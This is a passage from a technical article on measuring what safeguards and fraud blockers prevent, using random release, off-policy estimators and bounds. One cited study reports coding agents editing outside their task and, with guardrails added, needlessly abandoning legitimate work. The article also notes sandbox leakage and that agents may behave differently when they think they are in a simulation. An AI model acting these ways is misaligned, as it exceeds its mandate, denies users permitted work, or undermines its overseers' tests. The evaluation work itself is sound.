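The payments above 50 have a total weight of nine, and five of that is fraud. The precision of the existing policy, meaning the share of its blocks that stop fraud, is therefore 5/9. All the fraud in the table has a weight of six, so recall is 5/6. The analyst can use the same four rows to test thresholds that Stripe has never used:

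| Block payments scoring above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 | 6/6 |
| 50 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| 62 | 5/5 | 5/6 |

In these data, with the threshold raised to 62, the system would no longer block legitimate payments and would miss no additional fraud, but four payments are far too few to support that conclusion in practice. Manapat suggests bootstrapping to estimate how uncertain such a result is. The analyst randomly draws as many rows as the table contains, allowing repeats, then recalculates precision and recall, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates depend on which payments happened to go through.

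An ordinary A/B test compares the two policies that it runs, but the operator can use these records to test any number of policies. If the operator tries 50 thresholds on the same few hundred released cases, however, the one that looks best may be ahead by luck. The operator should check that threshold on cases released later.

### Repeated attempts and very heavy cases

Manapat reports two problems with the method. One is that payments aren't independent, because a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, that fraudster has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one payment through.

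The estimate would also be too high if each thief stopped after one success. Without blocking, there would be one theft per thief, but the test would record an average of 0.4 and multiply it by 20, giving an estimate of eight thefts per thief. Manapat's solution is to release a customer's whole payment session or none of it. AI agents also retry after a block, so an operator should make one random draw for each task and apply it to every request in that task. The standard error then depends on the number of tasks, which may be much smaller than the number of requests.

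The other problem was that Stripe's estimates of precision and recall fluctuated widely when it plotted them over a rolling 90-day window. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate changed a lot whenever such a payment entered or left the window. In the running example, the higher-scored half of the blocked requests contains 1,000 harms. If the operator released those requests with a probability of 0.1%, it would see about one harm and estimate 1,000, but it could easily see none and estimate zero, or see two and estimate 2,000.

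### What payment firms do now

Manapat's talks are years old, and Stripe may have changed its method since. Senthil Nathan wrote in an abstract that the company tried two approaches to this problem and preferred one, but he didn't say which. In Stripe's later article *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer wrote that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that around one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The first figure depends on an estimate of how many blocked payments would have proved legitimate, and the engineer didn't explain where it comes from. If both figures cover all attempted payments, Stripe blocks roughly as many legitimate payments as there are fraudulent ones, which would make releasing a blocked payment less dangerous than it sounds.

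Random release is still in use at the payments company Adyen, which settles a very small random share of all its merchants' payments, whatever their risk result. Adyen calls this "industry standard practice" in *Control traffic*, its help page for merchants. It labels these payments so that merchants can look them up and learn which of their rules block good customers.

Adyen never randomly releases a blocked payment of €2,000 or more. It also excludes payments from high-risk countries, payments that match a merchant's block or trust lists, and payments that it has already refused several times in a row. These limits reduce losses, including those from repeated attempts. But excluded payments have no chance of release, so a merchant that wants to relax its rules for large purchases will learn nothing about those purchases from these data. Adyen also keeps the released payments out of manual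 review. If a reviewer stopped some of them, the rest would look safer than the whole group.

In *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, the fraud specialist Chen Zamir gives 1% of traffic as the typical size of such a control group. He wrote the article for Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, and considers the method practical only for firms with heavy traffic and money to cover the losses. The running example supports his view, because a 1% release would let through only 20 of the 2,000 requests that matter for the laxer policy, and two of those 20 would cause harm.

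PayPal has also sought a patent on ways of choosing a control group. *Automatic Control Group Generation* (Sharma and Rouhsedaghat, 2026) notes that the system approves control-group payments automatically and loses money on the fraudulent ones. The application proposes using machine learning to keep the group representative while considering dollar amounts to limit losses. It doesn't show that PayPal uses this method. An operator that did would have to record each payment's chance of joining the group to calculate the weights.

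Some firms infer the missing labels instead. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a fraud-blocking policy trained at eBay on 2.06 million labelled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabelled blocked ones. A language model wrote the rule that rewards or penalises the policy on blocked payments. The language model was given 14 kinds of evidence but relied mainly on the risk score from eBay's newest model.

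On four later months of data, the new policy's precision was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher, depending on the recall, than that of a policy trained only on approved payments. Measuring precision requires fraud labels, so the test presumably covers only payments that eBay had let through. Qu and colleagues caution against treating the inferred rewards as true labels, because the newest model may lack the information that led to the original block. Letting a small random share of blocked payments through would show how often the model's score is right about them.

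### Choosing the release probabilities

Manapat imagines a risk team that is willing to let through $10,000 of fraud a month. At an average loss of $100, that would be 100 frauds. How the operator should spread them depends on what it wants to know. The table compares three ways of letting through some of the 4,000 automatically blocked requests in the running example, each with a limit of 60 harms.

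| Release probability, lower-scored half | Release probability, higher-scored half | Standard error, 200 harms in the lower half | Standard error, all 1,200 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 62 | 151 |
| 15% | 3% | 34 | 183 |
| 30% | 0% | 22 | No estimate |

Releasing blocked cases at a uniform rate gives the best estimate of all the harm the safeguard prevents. Release probabilities that fall as the score rises give a worse estimate of that total but a much better estimate for the laxer policy, which concerns only the lower half. Manapat's curve therefore suits an operator that wants to adjust its threshold. An operator that wants to know the classifier's overall detection rate should release high-scored cases at a rate closer to that for low-scored ones, if it can justify releasing them at all.

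A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the policies under consideration and release only cases that at least one of them would allow.
2. Set the release probability to zero wherever release would be indefensible, and treat those cases as unknown in the analysis.
3. Decide how precise the answer must be. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives p = H ÷ (H + SE²). Suppose the operator expects 200 extra harms and would reject the laxer policy at 300. For 300 to lie two standard errors away, the standard error must be 50, so p is 200 ÷ 2,700, or 7.4%.
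4. Check the cost under a pessimistic guess. At 7.4% the operator would release 148 requests. If 30% of them caused harm instead of the expected 10%, the test would cause 44 harms. A budget of 30 harms would require a release probability of 5%.
5. Set a minimum for every probability above zero. With a minimum of 1%, no single harm can add more than 100 to the estimate.
6. Limit the number or value of releases as well as the expected harm. Even if the 10% guess is right, a 5% release has about a 4% chance of causing 16 harms or more. The operator can't rely on stopping when harms reach a limit, because it may not hear of them for months.

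A limit on releases can change the release probabilities. If the system stops after ten releases each day, every later request that day has a release probability of zero, and the log should record it as zero.

The decision records described earlier include every field that Manapat recommends logging, such as the release probability and the proposed and final actions. The operator should also record anything that happened to a released action afterwards, such as a person stopping it.

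The operator should keep the same records for candidates that it did not release, so that it can check the random draw. With 2,000 candidates and a 5% chance of release, the number released should nearly always fall between about 80 and 120. If it is 160, something other than chance is probably affecting which ones are released.

### When nobody should release a blocked action

A harm budget treats harms as interchangeable losses that can be added up and paid for. That is reasonable for small card frauds, since the bank can refund the cardholder, but not for an agent's command that would delete the only copy of a hospital's records or a request for help making a weapon. Letting one of these through could do more damage than any improvement to the policy would be worth, and a low release probability only makes that damage less likely.

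Consent matters as much as size. A company may risk its own files to test a coding agent, but it can't accept a risk on behalf of customers whose personal details the agent might send to a stranger. Even in payments, the person who loses money may have had no say. In the ordinary dispute Manapat describes, the card processor takes the money back from the shop. The processor should at least tell shops that it releases some payments on purpose and repay their losses on them, because otherwise the shops are paying for its experiment.

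Some releases are illegal whatever the operator intends. A bank may not randomly let through payments to people under sanctions, and a judge could not randomly release murder suspects where the law makes them ineligible. A child-maltreatment hotline could perhaps randomise among calls that its staff consider borderline, but it could not justify ignoring a call that clearly describes a child in danger.

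Keeping every blocked request blocked also harms people. Of the 100 requests released in the running example, 90 are harmless, and the people who made them get something that the safeguard would have wrongly denied. If the operator then adopts the laxer policy, the people behind about 1,800 harmless requests in each later batch benefit too. These gains can justify a test when the possible harms are small and the operator can compensate the people affected, but not when a few people would suffer a severe loss to spare many others an inconvenience.

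### Replaying an agent's action in a sandbox

Unlike a bank, an operator of AI agents can copy an agent's working environment into a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and run the blocked action there. Since the test harms nobody, the operator can replay all 2,000 blocked requests and avoid sampling error.

The closest published example compares whole tasks instead of single blocked actions. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) used records of past failures to write 15 guardrails for coding agents. They then ran Claude Code on each of 100 tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without. Every run started in a fresh container with the same files, so nothing carried over between runs.

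| Result | Without the guardrails | With the guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as edits outside the task | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Runs that did everything correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in abnormal runs was 33 to 52 percentage points. In 41 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally only without the guardrails, and in three it did so only with them. Repeating the runs matters because a language model may act differently from the same starting point.

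The result shows what paired runs can measure, but the experiment's design limits what an operator can conclude from it. Each task contained a deliberate trap, so 69% is a poor estimate of how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary work. The guardrails were extra instructions to the agent and did not block anything. The three people who judged the runs could also see which ones had the guardrails, which may have influenced their verdicts.

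Replaying a blocked production action is harder than rerunning a prepared task. The operator needs a copy of the files, databases and permissions as they stood at the moment of the block, but it can't copy the person who would have received the agent's email or the outside company whose system would have acted on the agent's request. If a quarter of the 200 harms in the running example depend on something outside the copy, the replays would reveal only 150, however often they were repeated. Where it is acceptable to let a small random share of blocked actions through, the operator can also replay those actions and see how many of the real harms the sandbox reproduces.

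A sandbox can also leak, as Anthropic's supposedly sealed test environment did. An agent may behave differently if it believes it is in a simulation, so a replay could overstate or understate the harm its actions would cause in the real world.

### Random audits

Another kind of random selection is the random audit, which the US Internal Revenue Service has used on tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. An audit works because checking a return doesn't change whether it is correct. The same applies to a quarantined attachment. Planted test cases also have known answers, but they can't show how common harm is in real traffic.

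If auditors examine a random 400 of the 2,000 blocked requests and can tell which would have caused harm, they should find about 40 that would have. This gives an estimate of 200 among all 2,000, with a standard error of 28. The audit causes no harm, while a random release would need to cause 40 harms to be as precise.

The drawback is that auditors judge whether a request was harmful instead of observing the outcome. If they wrongly called 5% of the harmless requests harmful, they would count about 58 harms instead of 40 and estimate 290. Zamir recommends having experienced investigators examine a sample of declined payments, but accepts that some cases will remain unclear. Asking the customer can settle some of them, though he warns that thieves will answer "yes, it was me" if that automatically lifts the block.

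Insurers face a related problem because they usually investigate only the claims that look suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that they can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud this way. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. If one claim has a predicted 60% chance of fraud and another has 20%, the insurer is three times as likely to investigate the first.

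This curve rises with the score, while Manapat's falls. The difference makes sense because an investigation costs about the same for any claim, whereas releasing a riskier payment costs more on average. An auditor can therefore focus on the high-scoring cases that a random release has to avoid.

### Releasing only what can be undone

An operator can also limit random release to actions it can reverse. It might let an agent edit files that have a backup, or hold a payment for three days before the money leaves. This removes much of the ethical objection, provided somebody notices the harm in time to undo it.

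The resulting estimate covers only the reversible actions, which are probably less harmful than the rest. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 requests are reversible and 5% of them would cause harm, while 17.5% of the other 800 would. Releasing a random 5% of the reversible requests would reveal about three harms, and scaling up would give the correct estimate of 60. If the operator applied the 5% harm rate to all 2,000 requests, it would predict 100 harms, half the true number. The operator can conclude only that the laxer policy would add about 60 harms from reversible requests and anywhere from 0 to 800 from the others.

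The precautions can also change the outcome. If the operator watches released actions closely and stops the ones that start to go wrong, it measures the harm of releasing them under close watch. If it then adopts the laxer policy without the extra watching, it can expect more harm than it measured in the test. It can reduce this error by recording every action that somebody stopped or reversed and including the harm that would probably have followed, though estimating that harm is again a matter of judgement.

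## Estimating a policy that was never run

An operator that has released a random share of its blocked requests can use the records for off-policy evaluation, even of policies devised after the test. For each request i, the evaluator needs the recorded characteristics xᵢ, the final action aᵢ, the outcome Yᵢ (0 for a blocked request, as before), and pᵢ, the probability that the logging policy would take that action. The evaluator also needs π(aᵢ|xᵢ), the probability that the new policy π would take the same action. For a fixed-threshold policy, this probability is always 1 or 0.

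### Four estimators

The first option is an outcome model, which predicts the harm rate g(x, a) for requests with characteristics x after action a:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ g(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

Here π(xᵢ) is the action the new policy would take. The evaluator predicts the harm from every request under that action and averages the predictions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the analyst fits such a model without regard to the policy being evaluated, so it may be accurate mainly on requests that matter little to the evaluation. A model trained on production labels learns mostly from ordinary allowed requests, but evaluating the laxer policy requires predictions for suspicious ones.

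Importance weighting uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) ÷ pᵢ

A recorded harm gets more weight if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the logging policy did, and less weight if less often. The laxer policy would always allow a request that the operator released with probability 0.05, so a harm recorded after such a release gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, as in the previous section.

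The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of the number of requests:

estimate = Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Self-normalisation corrects for chance variation in how many requests the random draw releases. Suppose the draw released 120 of the 2,000 requests instead of 100, and 12 caused harm. Importance weighting would estimate 12 × 20 = 240 harms. Self-normalisation applies the observed rate of 12 in 120, or 10%, to all 2,000 requests and estimates 200. It introduces a small bias when there are few labels, and it improves precision only slightly when harm is rare. For the 2,000 lower-scored requests, the standard error falls only from 62 to 58. For the higher-scored half, where 50% would cause harm, it would fall from 138 to 97.

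The doubly robust estimator combines a model with weights:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [g(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − g(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the recorded outcomes to correct them. Suppose the model predicts 100 harms, or 5% of the 2,000 requests. At that rate, there would be five harms among the 100 released requests, but 10 occur. Each released request represents 20 requests, so the five extra harms add 100 to the prediction, and the estimate is 200.

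### Which ingredient may be wrong

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. The table shows what happens when the evaluator gets one or both wrong. In every row, the true release probability is 5%, and 10 of the 100 released requests cause harm.

| Harm rate the model predicts | Release probability the evaluator assumes | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
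|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 30% | 5% | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 5% | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of two errors. The first is the predicted harm rate minus the true rate, and the second is 1 minus the true probability divided by the assumed one. In the fourth row, these are −5 percentage points and 0.5, so the estimate is 2.5 points too low, or 50 harms among 2,000 requests. When both errors are small, the bias is very small. But in the last row, the assumed probability is far too low, so the second error is −4 and the doubly robust estimate is less accurate than the model's alone.

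Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets with between 214 and 20,000 items. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome for each item and compared the estimates with the known answer, repeating this 500 times. Only the estimates from the outcome model alone were biased, and the doubly robust estimates were typically closer to the truth. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random with known probabilities, which favors methods that use weights. They say that accurate estimates of either the outcomes or these probabilities are rare in practice.

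A model improves precision much more if it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Predicting 5% for every request reduces the standard error from 62 to 59. If a better model could identify a group of 300 requests containing 150 of the 200 harms, the standard error would fall to about 48. The evaluator should train the model on different requests from those used for the correction. Otherwise, a flexible model can memorise the outcomes of the released requests, and comparing its predictions with those outcomes will no longer reveal its errors.

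### Why weights cannot replace missing cases

Every estimator that relies on weights needs overlap. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) calls this condition full support and proves that, without it, the importance-weighted estimate leaves out exactly the outcomes of the actions that the logging policy never took.

In the running example's original logs, from before any random release, the fixed threshold gave the 2,000 lower-scored requests no chance of going ahead. All of them were blocked, and the laxer policy would not block them, so each gets a weight of zero. All the other requests get a weight of 1. The estimate for the laxer policy is therefore 540 harms, the same as for the logging policy, and it leaves out all 200 harms that the laxer policy would add.

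The software gives no warning because it never divides by zero. It would do so only when weighting a release that the logged policy could never have made, and the log contains no such releases. An operator searching for the least restrictive policy that does not increase estimated harm would conclude that it could release all 4,000 blocked requests without adding harm, when releasing them would add 1,200 harms. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that choosing policies by such estimates can fail badly even with unlimited data.

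Many programs can hide this problem by clipping the weights, which means capping them so that a few cases don't dominate the estimate. Clipping reduces variance, but the problem here is bias, and there are no large weights to cap. Clipping can also distort the estimate where overlap exists. With a cap of 10, the 10 harms among the released requests would produce an estimate of 100 instead of 200.

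The doubly robust estimator extrapolates instead. If no blocked request was released, there are no observed outcomes to compare with the model's predictions, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's prediction. A model that carried over the 7.5% harm rate of the closest allowed requests would predict 150 extra harms. This estimate uses no outcomes from blocked requests, even though the report might call it doubly robust.

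Another mistake is to treat a model's score as the probability of acceptance. A lending simulation in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* includes a doubly robust method that uses the predicted chance of repayment this way. The simulated lender accepted everyone above 0.5 and nobody below, so an applicant with a score of 0.4 had no chance of a loan, but the method treated that chance as 40%. After repeated retraining with this method, the model diverged and its predictions became very inaccurate. The paper suggests the fixed threshold as a likely cause.

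Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions that the log doesn't cover. An operator can forbid those actions, explicitly extrapolate their outcomes, or consider only policies that rarely take them. They found restricting the policies particularly effective for learning a good policy, but none of the three options shows what the uncovered actions would cause.

### How to detect weak overlap

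The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. The 100 released requests each have a weight of 20, so their effective sample size is 2,000² ÷ 40,000 = 100. If we add one request that the operator released with a probability of 0.0005, its weight is 2,000. The effective sample size then drops to about four, because that one request holds half the total weight. Plotting the weights from largest to smallest makes such a request easy to spot.

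But a large effective sample size doesn't prove that there is overlap. In the original logs, 98,000 requests have a weight of 1 and 2,000 have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 98,000 out of 100,000. For the requests that the two policies treat differently, it is zero, so the evaluator should calculate it separately for those requests.

The average weight is another check. It should be close to 1, but in the original logs it is 0.98. The missing 2% is the share of the new policy's decisions that the logging policy never took, which Sachdeva and colleagues call support divergence. A self-normalised estimate gives a harm rate of 0.55%, but it hides this shortfall because it divides by the total weight.

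Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same weakness when comparing language models. They used 4,961 user prompts and five versions of a model, with GPT-5's ratings as the truth. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% of the sample, but the weighted estimates still picked the better of two versions only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The old model had produced too few answers of the kinds typical of the new ones. These made up only 19% to 49% of its logged answers, below the 70% minimum that Landesberg and Narayan recommend before relying on logs alone.

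Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge identified the better version 94% of the time. This method works when someone can grade an answer by reading it. A safeguard's evaluator can run a new classifier on old requests, but cannot tell whether a blocked payment would have been disputed. But a safeguard chooses among a few actions rather than countless possible texts, so overlap is much easier to arrange. Landesberg and Narayan also say that evaluation from logs may work in such limited settings.

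### Probabilities fitted to reviewers' decisions

An operator that uses a random number generator to release requests knows the release probabilities. When reviewers decide instead, analysts have to estimate the probability of approval by fitting a model to past decisions, and they use those estimates in the weights.

Suppose the operator again considers dropping review and allowing all 6,000 reviewed requests. Reviewers approved 75% of them, and suppose nothing in the log helps predict which ones. Weighting each of the 90 harms among the approved requests by 1 ÷ 0.75 gives an estimate of 120 harms. The true number is 390. The estimate is too low because reviewers used information that never reached the log, and approved only 23% of the harmful requests compared with 79% of the harmless ones.

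Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, distinguish the nominal probability of a decision, which depends only on recorded characteristics, from the true probability, which also depends on unrecorded factors. If the two differ, the log alone is not enough to identify a policy's results. Checking the fitted model doesn't reveal the problem, because its estimate of 75% is exactly right for the group as a whole.

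The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either. An outcome model trained on approved requests would predict a 2% harm rate, or 120 harms among the 6,000. It would predict 90 harms among the approved requests, which matches the number observed, so the correction would be zero. The outcome model and the estimated approval probabilities are both wrong because they leave out the same unrecorded information.

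An unrecorded factor can also make a useful action look harmful. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of weather or road conditions that affect both when a driver brakes and how likely an accident is. If the log doesn't record that the road was icy, braking may seem to cause accidents.

Such errors can change which policy looks best. Jin and colleagues re-analysed data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, where parents' unrecorded reasons for enrolling a child may also affect how the child does. Under a standard method, the recommended policy was to enrol no children. When they allowed for some influence from unrecorded factors, the recommended policy was to give priority to children from poorer families with less educated mothers. This kind of check is called sensitivity analysis, which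 the next section explains.

### When labels are both selective and late

The errors from selection and delay multiply. An evaluator who looked only at allowed requests after 30 days would see a harm rate of 0.2% and predict four extra harms from the 2,000 blocked requests that the laxer policy would release, when the true number is 200. Selection makes the estimate too low by a factor of 20, because the harm rate is 10% for blocked requests and 0.5% for allowed ones. Delay lowers it by a further factor of 2.5, because the allowed requests show a harm rate of only 0.2% after 30 days.

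The order of the corrections matters when release probabilities and reporting delays vary. If both were constant, the order wouldn't matter, because both corrections are multiplications. Suppose the operator also releases 1% of the 2,000 higher-scored requests, and people report harms from those requests faster.

| | Lower-scored half | Higher-scored half |
|---|---|---|
| Released requests | 100 | 20 |
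| Harms reported within 30 days | 4 | 7 |
| Share of harms reported by then | 40% | 70% |
| Harms after correcting for delay | 10 | 10 |
| Weight | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated harms | 200 | 1,000 |

Correcting each half for delay and then applying the weights gives the true total of 1,200 harms. Suppose the evaluator instead applies the weights first, getting 80 + 700 = 780 reported harms, and then divides by one overall share of harms reported so far. Using the share from released requests, 11 of 20 or 55%, gives about 1,418. Using the 40% share from allowed requests gives 1,950.

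The evaluator should therefore link harms to requests first, then correct for delay separately for each kind of request, and then weight by release probability. Linking comes first because a single false link to a request released with a probability of 0.1% would add 1,000 harms to the estimated total. An outcome model should also predict eventual harm. If it predicts harm within 30 days, the evaluator has to compare its predictions with 30-day outcomes and correct both for delay.

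The share reported for blocked requests is the hardest number to obtain. The operator can learn it only from earlier releases whose outcome window has closed, so a new programme of random release may need to run for several months before it provides any data for this correction.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent's task may involve dozens of decisions by the safeguard, and an early decision affects which later requests the agent makes. To estimate harm per task, the evaluator multiplies the weights of all the steps:

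task weight = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Suppose the logging policy chooses randomly and has a 90% chance at each step of taking the action that the new policy would take. The evaluator can use a task only if the two policies' actions match at every step.

| Steps in the task | Matching tasks out of 10,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,487 | 2.9 |
| 50 | about 52 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.3 on average | 37,649 |

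Even though the policies usually agree, 10,000 tasks of 100 steps will probably contain no match. The problem is less severe for a small change to a safeguard, since steps that both policies treat the same way have a weight of 1. But if a task includes three blocked requests that the new policy would allow, and the operator released each independently with probability 0.05, the task's weight is 20³, or 8,000. Drawing one random number for the whole task, as recommended earlier for repeated attempts, keeps the weight at 20.

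*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. The test used the records of 500 intensive-care patients, with an average of nearly ten decisions each, but the effective sample size was only 1.9 patients. One patient held two-thirds of the total weight, and the software capped 47% of the step weights. Even a model trained only to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of about 2.5, because small differences at each step multiplied.

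Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that the policy beat the clinicians by 0.214 on a scale from about −1 for death to 1 for survival, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. A separate estimate from an outcome model agreed, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same model, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. The interval also omits uncertainty in the fitted models because it treats them as fixed. One of the other policies they tested scored 1.14, which is above the highest possible value. Pei and colleagues say that their figures are not identified treatment effects. Given an effective sample of two patients, the reported advantage justifies studying the policy further but does not justify using it.

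At another hospital, they evaluated a blend of each policy with the clinicians' usual behaviour, choosing the proportions so that no step weight exceeded 20. This kept the effective sample size much larger. An operator can likewise evaluate a small move towards a new policy, but the result applies only to that small move.

Another way to avoid multiplying weights is to evaluate each decision separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for each turn of a conversation and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run results. This method can show whether a different reply would have worked better at one point in a conversation, but not how the conversation would have gone if every reply had followed the new policy.

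Sometimes nobody knows the step probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with records that may come from several models, prompts and versions of an agent. Its method trains a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to each action, and runs the new agent in that simulation. A world model is an elaborate outcome model, and when it predicts the response to an action that never appears in the log, it is again extrapolating.

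### People and attackers who adapt

Every estimate so far assumes that the same requests would arrive under the new policy. Suppose the evaluator knows exactly what all 2,000 requests would have caused, and that the laxer policy would have added 200 harms on the old traffic. After the operator adopts that policy, thieves notice that certain payments now go through, and they rewrite 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the higher-scored half to score below the new threshold. The policy now adds 300 harms. No method could have found the extra 100 in the old records, because the rewritten requests did not exist yet.

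A small random release may miss them too. A thief gains little by redesigning a fraud around a type of request if only one attempt in 20 succeeds and the thief can't discover why. The thief gains much more once every such request goes through.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* examines a lender that keeps retraining its model while applicants respond to it. If the lender could see every outcome, and applicants didn't respond too strongly, retraining would settle on a stable model that is best for the population it produces. When the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, retraining isn't guaranteed to reach such a model, even if applicants don't respond to the model at all.

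The paper proves this with a simple example. Every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a certain characteristic. The model has one weight, which can raise the scores of applicants with the characteristic and lower the scores of those without it, but not the reverse. If the model were trained on every applicant's outcome, the best weight would be zero. But a lender that accepts only applicants with the characteristic sees all of them repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. Retraining can't correct this error because the lender never observes that the other 90% would also repay.

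The proposed remedy assumes the worst plausible outcome for each rejected applicant, within limits set by similar accepted ones. In the lending simulation, over 400 rounds of retraining, this performed almost as well as knowing every applicant's outcome. The limits depend on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which the lender can't learn from a fixed threshold. The estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was nearly twice the true value, but using it barely increased the model's loss, which suggests that even a modest random sample can be useful. However, applicants' credit scores in the simulation responded to each decision in a simple, known way, whereas attackers look for whatever weakness a policy has.

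### What a staged rollout adds

A staged rollout applies the new policy to a small group first and then to larger ones. If the operator chooses the groups at random, it can compare total harm under both policies over the same period. This comparison includes the effects of retries, changes in reviewers' workload and any adaptation that has already begun. The operator should randomise by account or customer, not by request, so that a person or agent who tries again is subject to the same policy.

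This comparison needs more data than random release because the 540 harms that occur under both policies add noise. The table assumes that each harm falls on a different account and that nobody adapts.

| Share under the laxer policy, or share released at random | Extra harms caused | Standard error, staged rollout | Standard error, random release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 273 | 141 |
| 10% | 20 | 88 | 42 |
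| 50% | 100 | 49 | 14 |

A 1% stage can reveal a serious software fault but provides almost no information about a change of 200 harms. Operators often treat a first stage with no apparent problems as evidence of safety, but these figures show that this evidence may be very weak.

The two methods work best together. If random release gives an estimate of 200 extra harms and the rollout gives a much higher one, people may have changed their behavior in response to the new policy, which the old records would not reflect. Detecting this takes a lot of traffic. With a 5% release and a 50% rollout, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 79, so a gap of 100 could easily be chance.

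Attackers can also distort the comparison by moving between groups. Suppose half the accounts are under the laxer policy, and thieves shift 50 successful frauds to them from the other half. Total harm stays the same, but the count rises from 370 to 420 in the laxer group and falls from 270 to 220 in the other. Doubling the difference to cover all accounts then gives an estimate of 400 extra harms under the laxer policy instead of 200. Randomising whole client organisations or regions makes such moves harder but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

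Some researchers use live tests to fill gaps in the log. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that tries only the actions the log doesn't cover and uses old records for the rest. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) describes a similar method for agents that take many steps. It estimates which combinations of situation and action the new policy would often reach but the log rarely contains, then chooses a limited number of trials to cover them. In two simulated environments and a driving study based on Waymo's road data, this gave more accurate estimates than using logs alone or choosing trials in other ways. An operator could run such trials in a sandbox before a rollout, though a sandbox contains no real attackers.

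Late labels slow a staged rollout. If the operator waits 90 days for outcomes after each of three stages, the rollout takes more than nine months. Attackers may also wait until most accounts are under the new policy before they put effort into beating it. The operator can watch for this by keeping a random 5% of accounts on the old policy after launch and continuing to compare the two groups, if leaving people on the old policy is still defensible.

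## Comparing policies when random release is not possible

Random release and staged rollouts both deliberately let some harmful actions through, which some operators cannot accept. These operators can still compare policies using their existing records, but the result is usually a range, and its width depends on what the evaluator assumes about the missing labels.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski showed how much an evaluator can learn without assuming anything about the missing labels. The evaluator first fills in every missing label as harmless and then fills in every one as harmful. In the running example, 5,500 requests have no label, so without safeguards there would be between 540 and 6,040 harms in 100,000 requests. In the earlier notation, where q is the share of requests that went ahead and p₁ their harm rate,

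q × p₁ ≤ harm rate without safeguards ≤ q × p₁ + (1 − q)

The width of this range is 1 − q, the share of requests without labels. For the laxer policy, the same method gives the range mentioned earlier, 0 to 2,000 additional harms.

Worst-case reasoning can settle a comparison between two policies even when it gives only a wide range for each. Suppose the operator counts wrong decisions, meaning harmful requests allowed plus harmless ones stopped. The logging policy made between 540 and 6,040 wrong decisions, depending on how many of the 5,500 requests it stopped were harmless. The stricter policy would make between 2,240 and 7,740. The ranges overlap, but both policies stop the same 5,500 requests, so any harmless ones among them add equally to both totals. The stricter policy would therefore make exactly 1,700 more wrong decisions, whatever the unknown labels are.

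*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies the same principle to the harder problem of whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without widening the gap between them in how often each decision is made. It compares the existing algorithm with the alternatives under the same assumed values for the missing labels. If no possible set of labels makes the existing algorithm one of the best available, the paper constructs a single alternative that performs better whatever the labels are. The paper is a preliminary version that does not yet include its applications to real data.

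### What each assumption buys

An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to add assumptions. Adding them one at a time shows which ones the conclusion depends on.

| Assumption added | Harms the laxer policy would add | Harms without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
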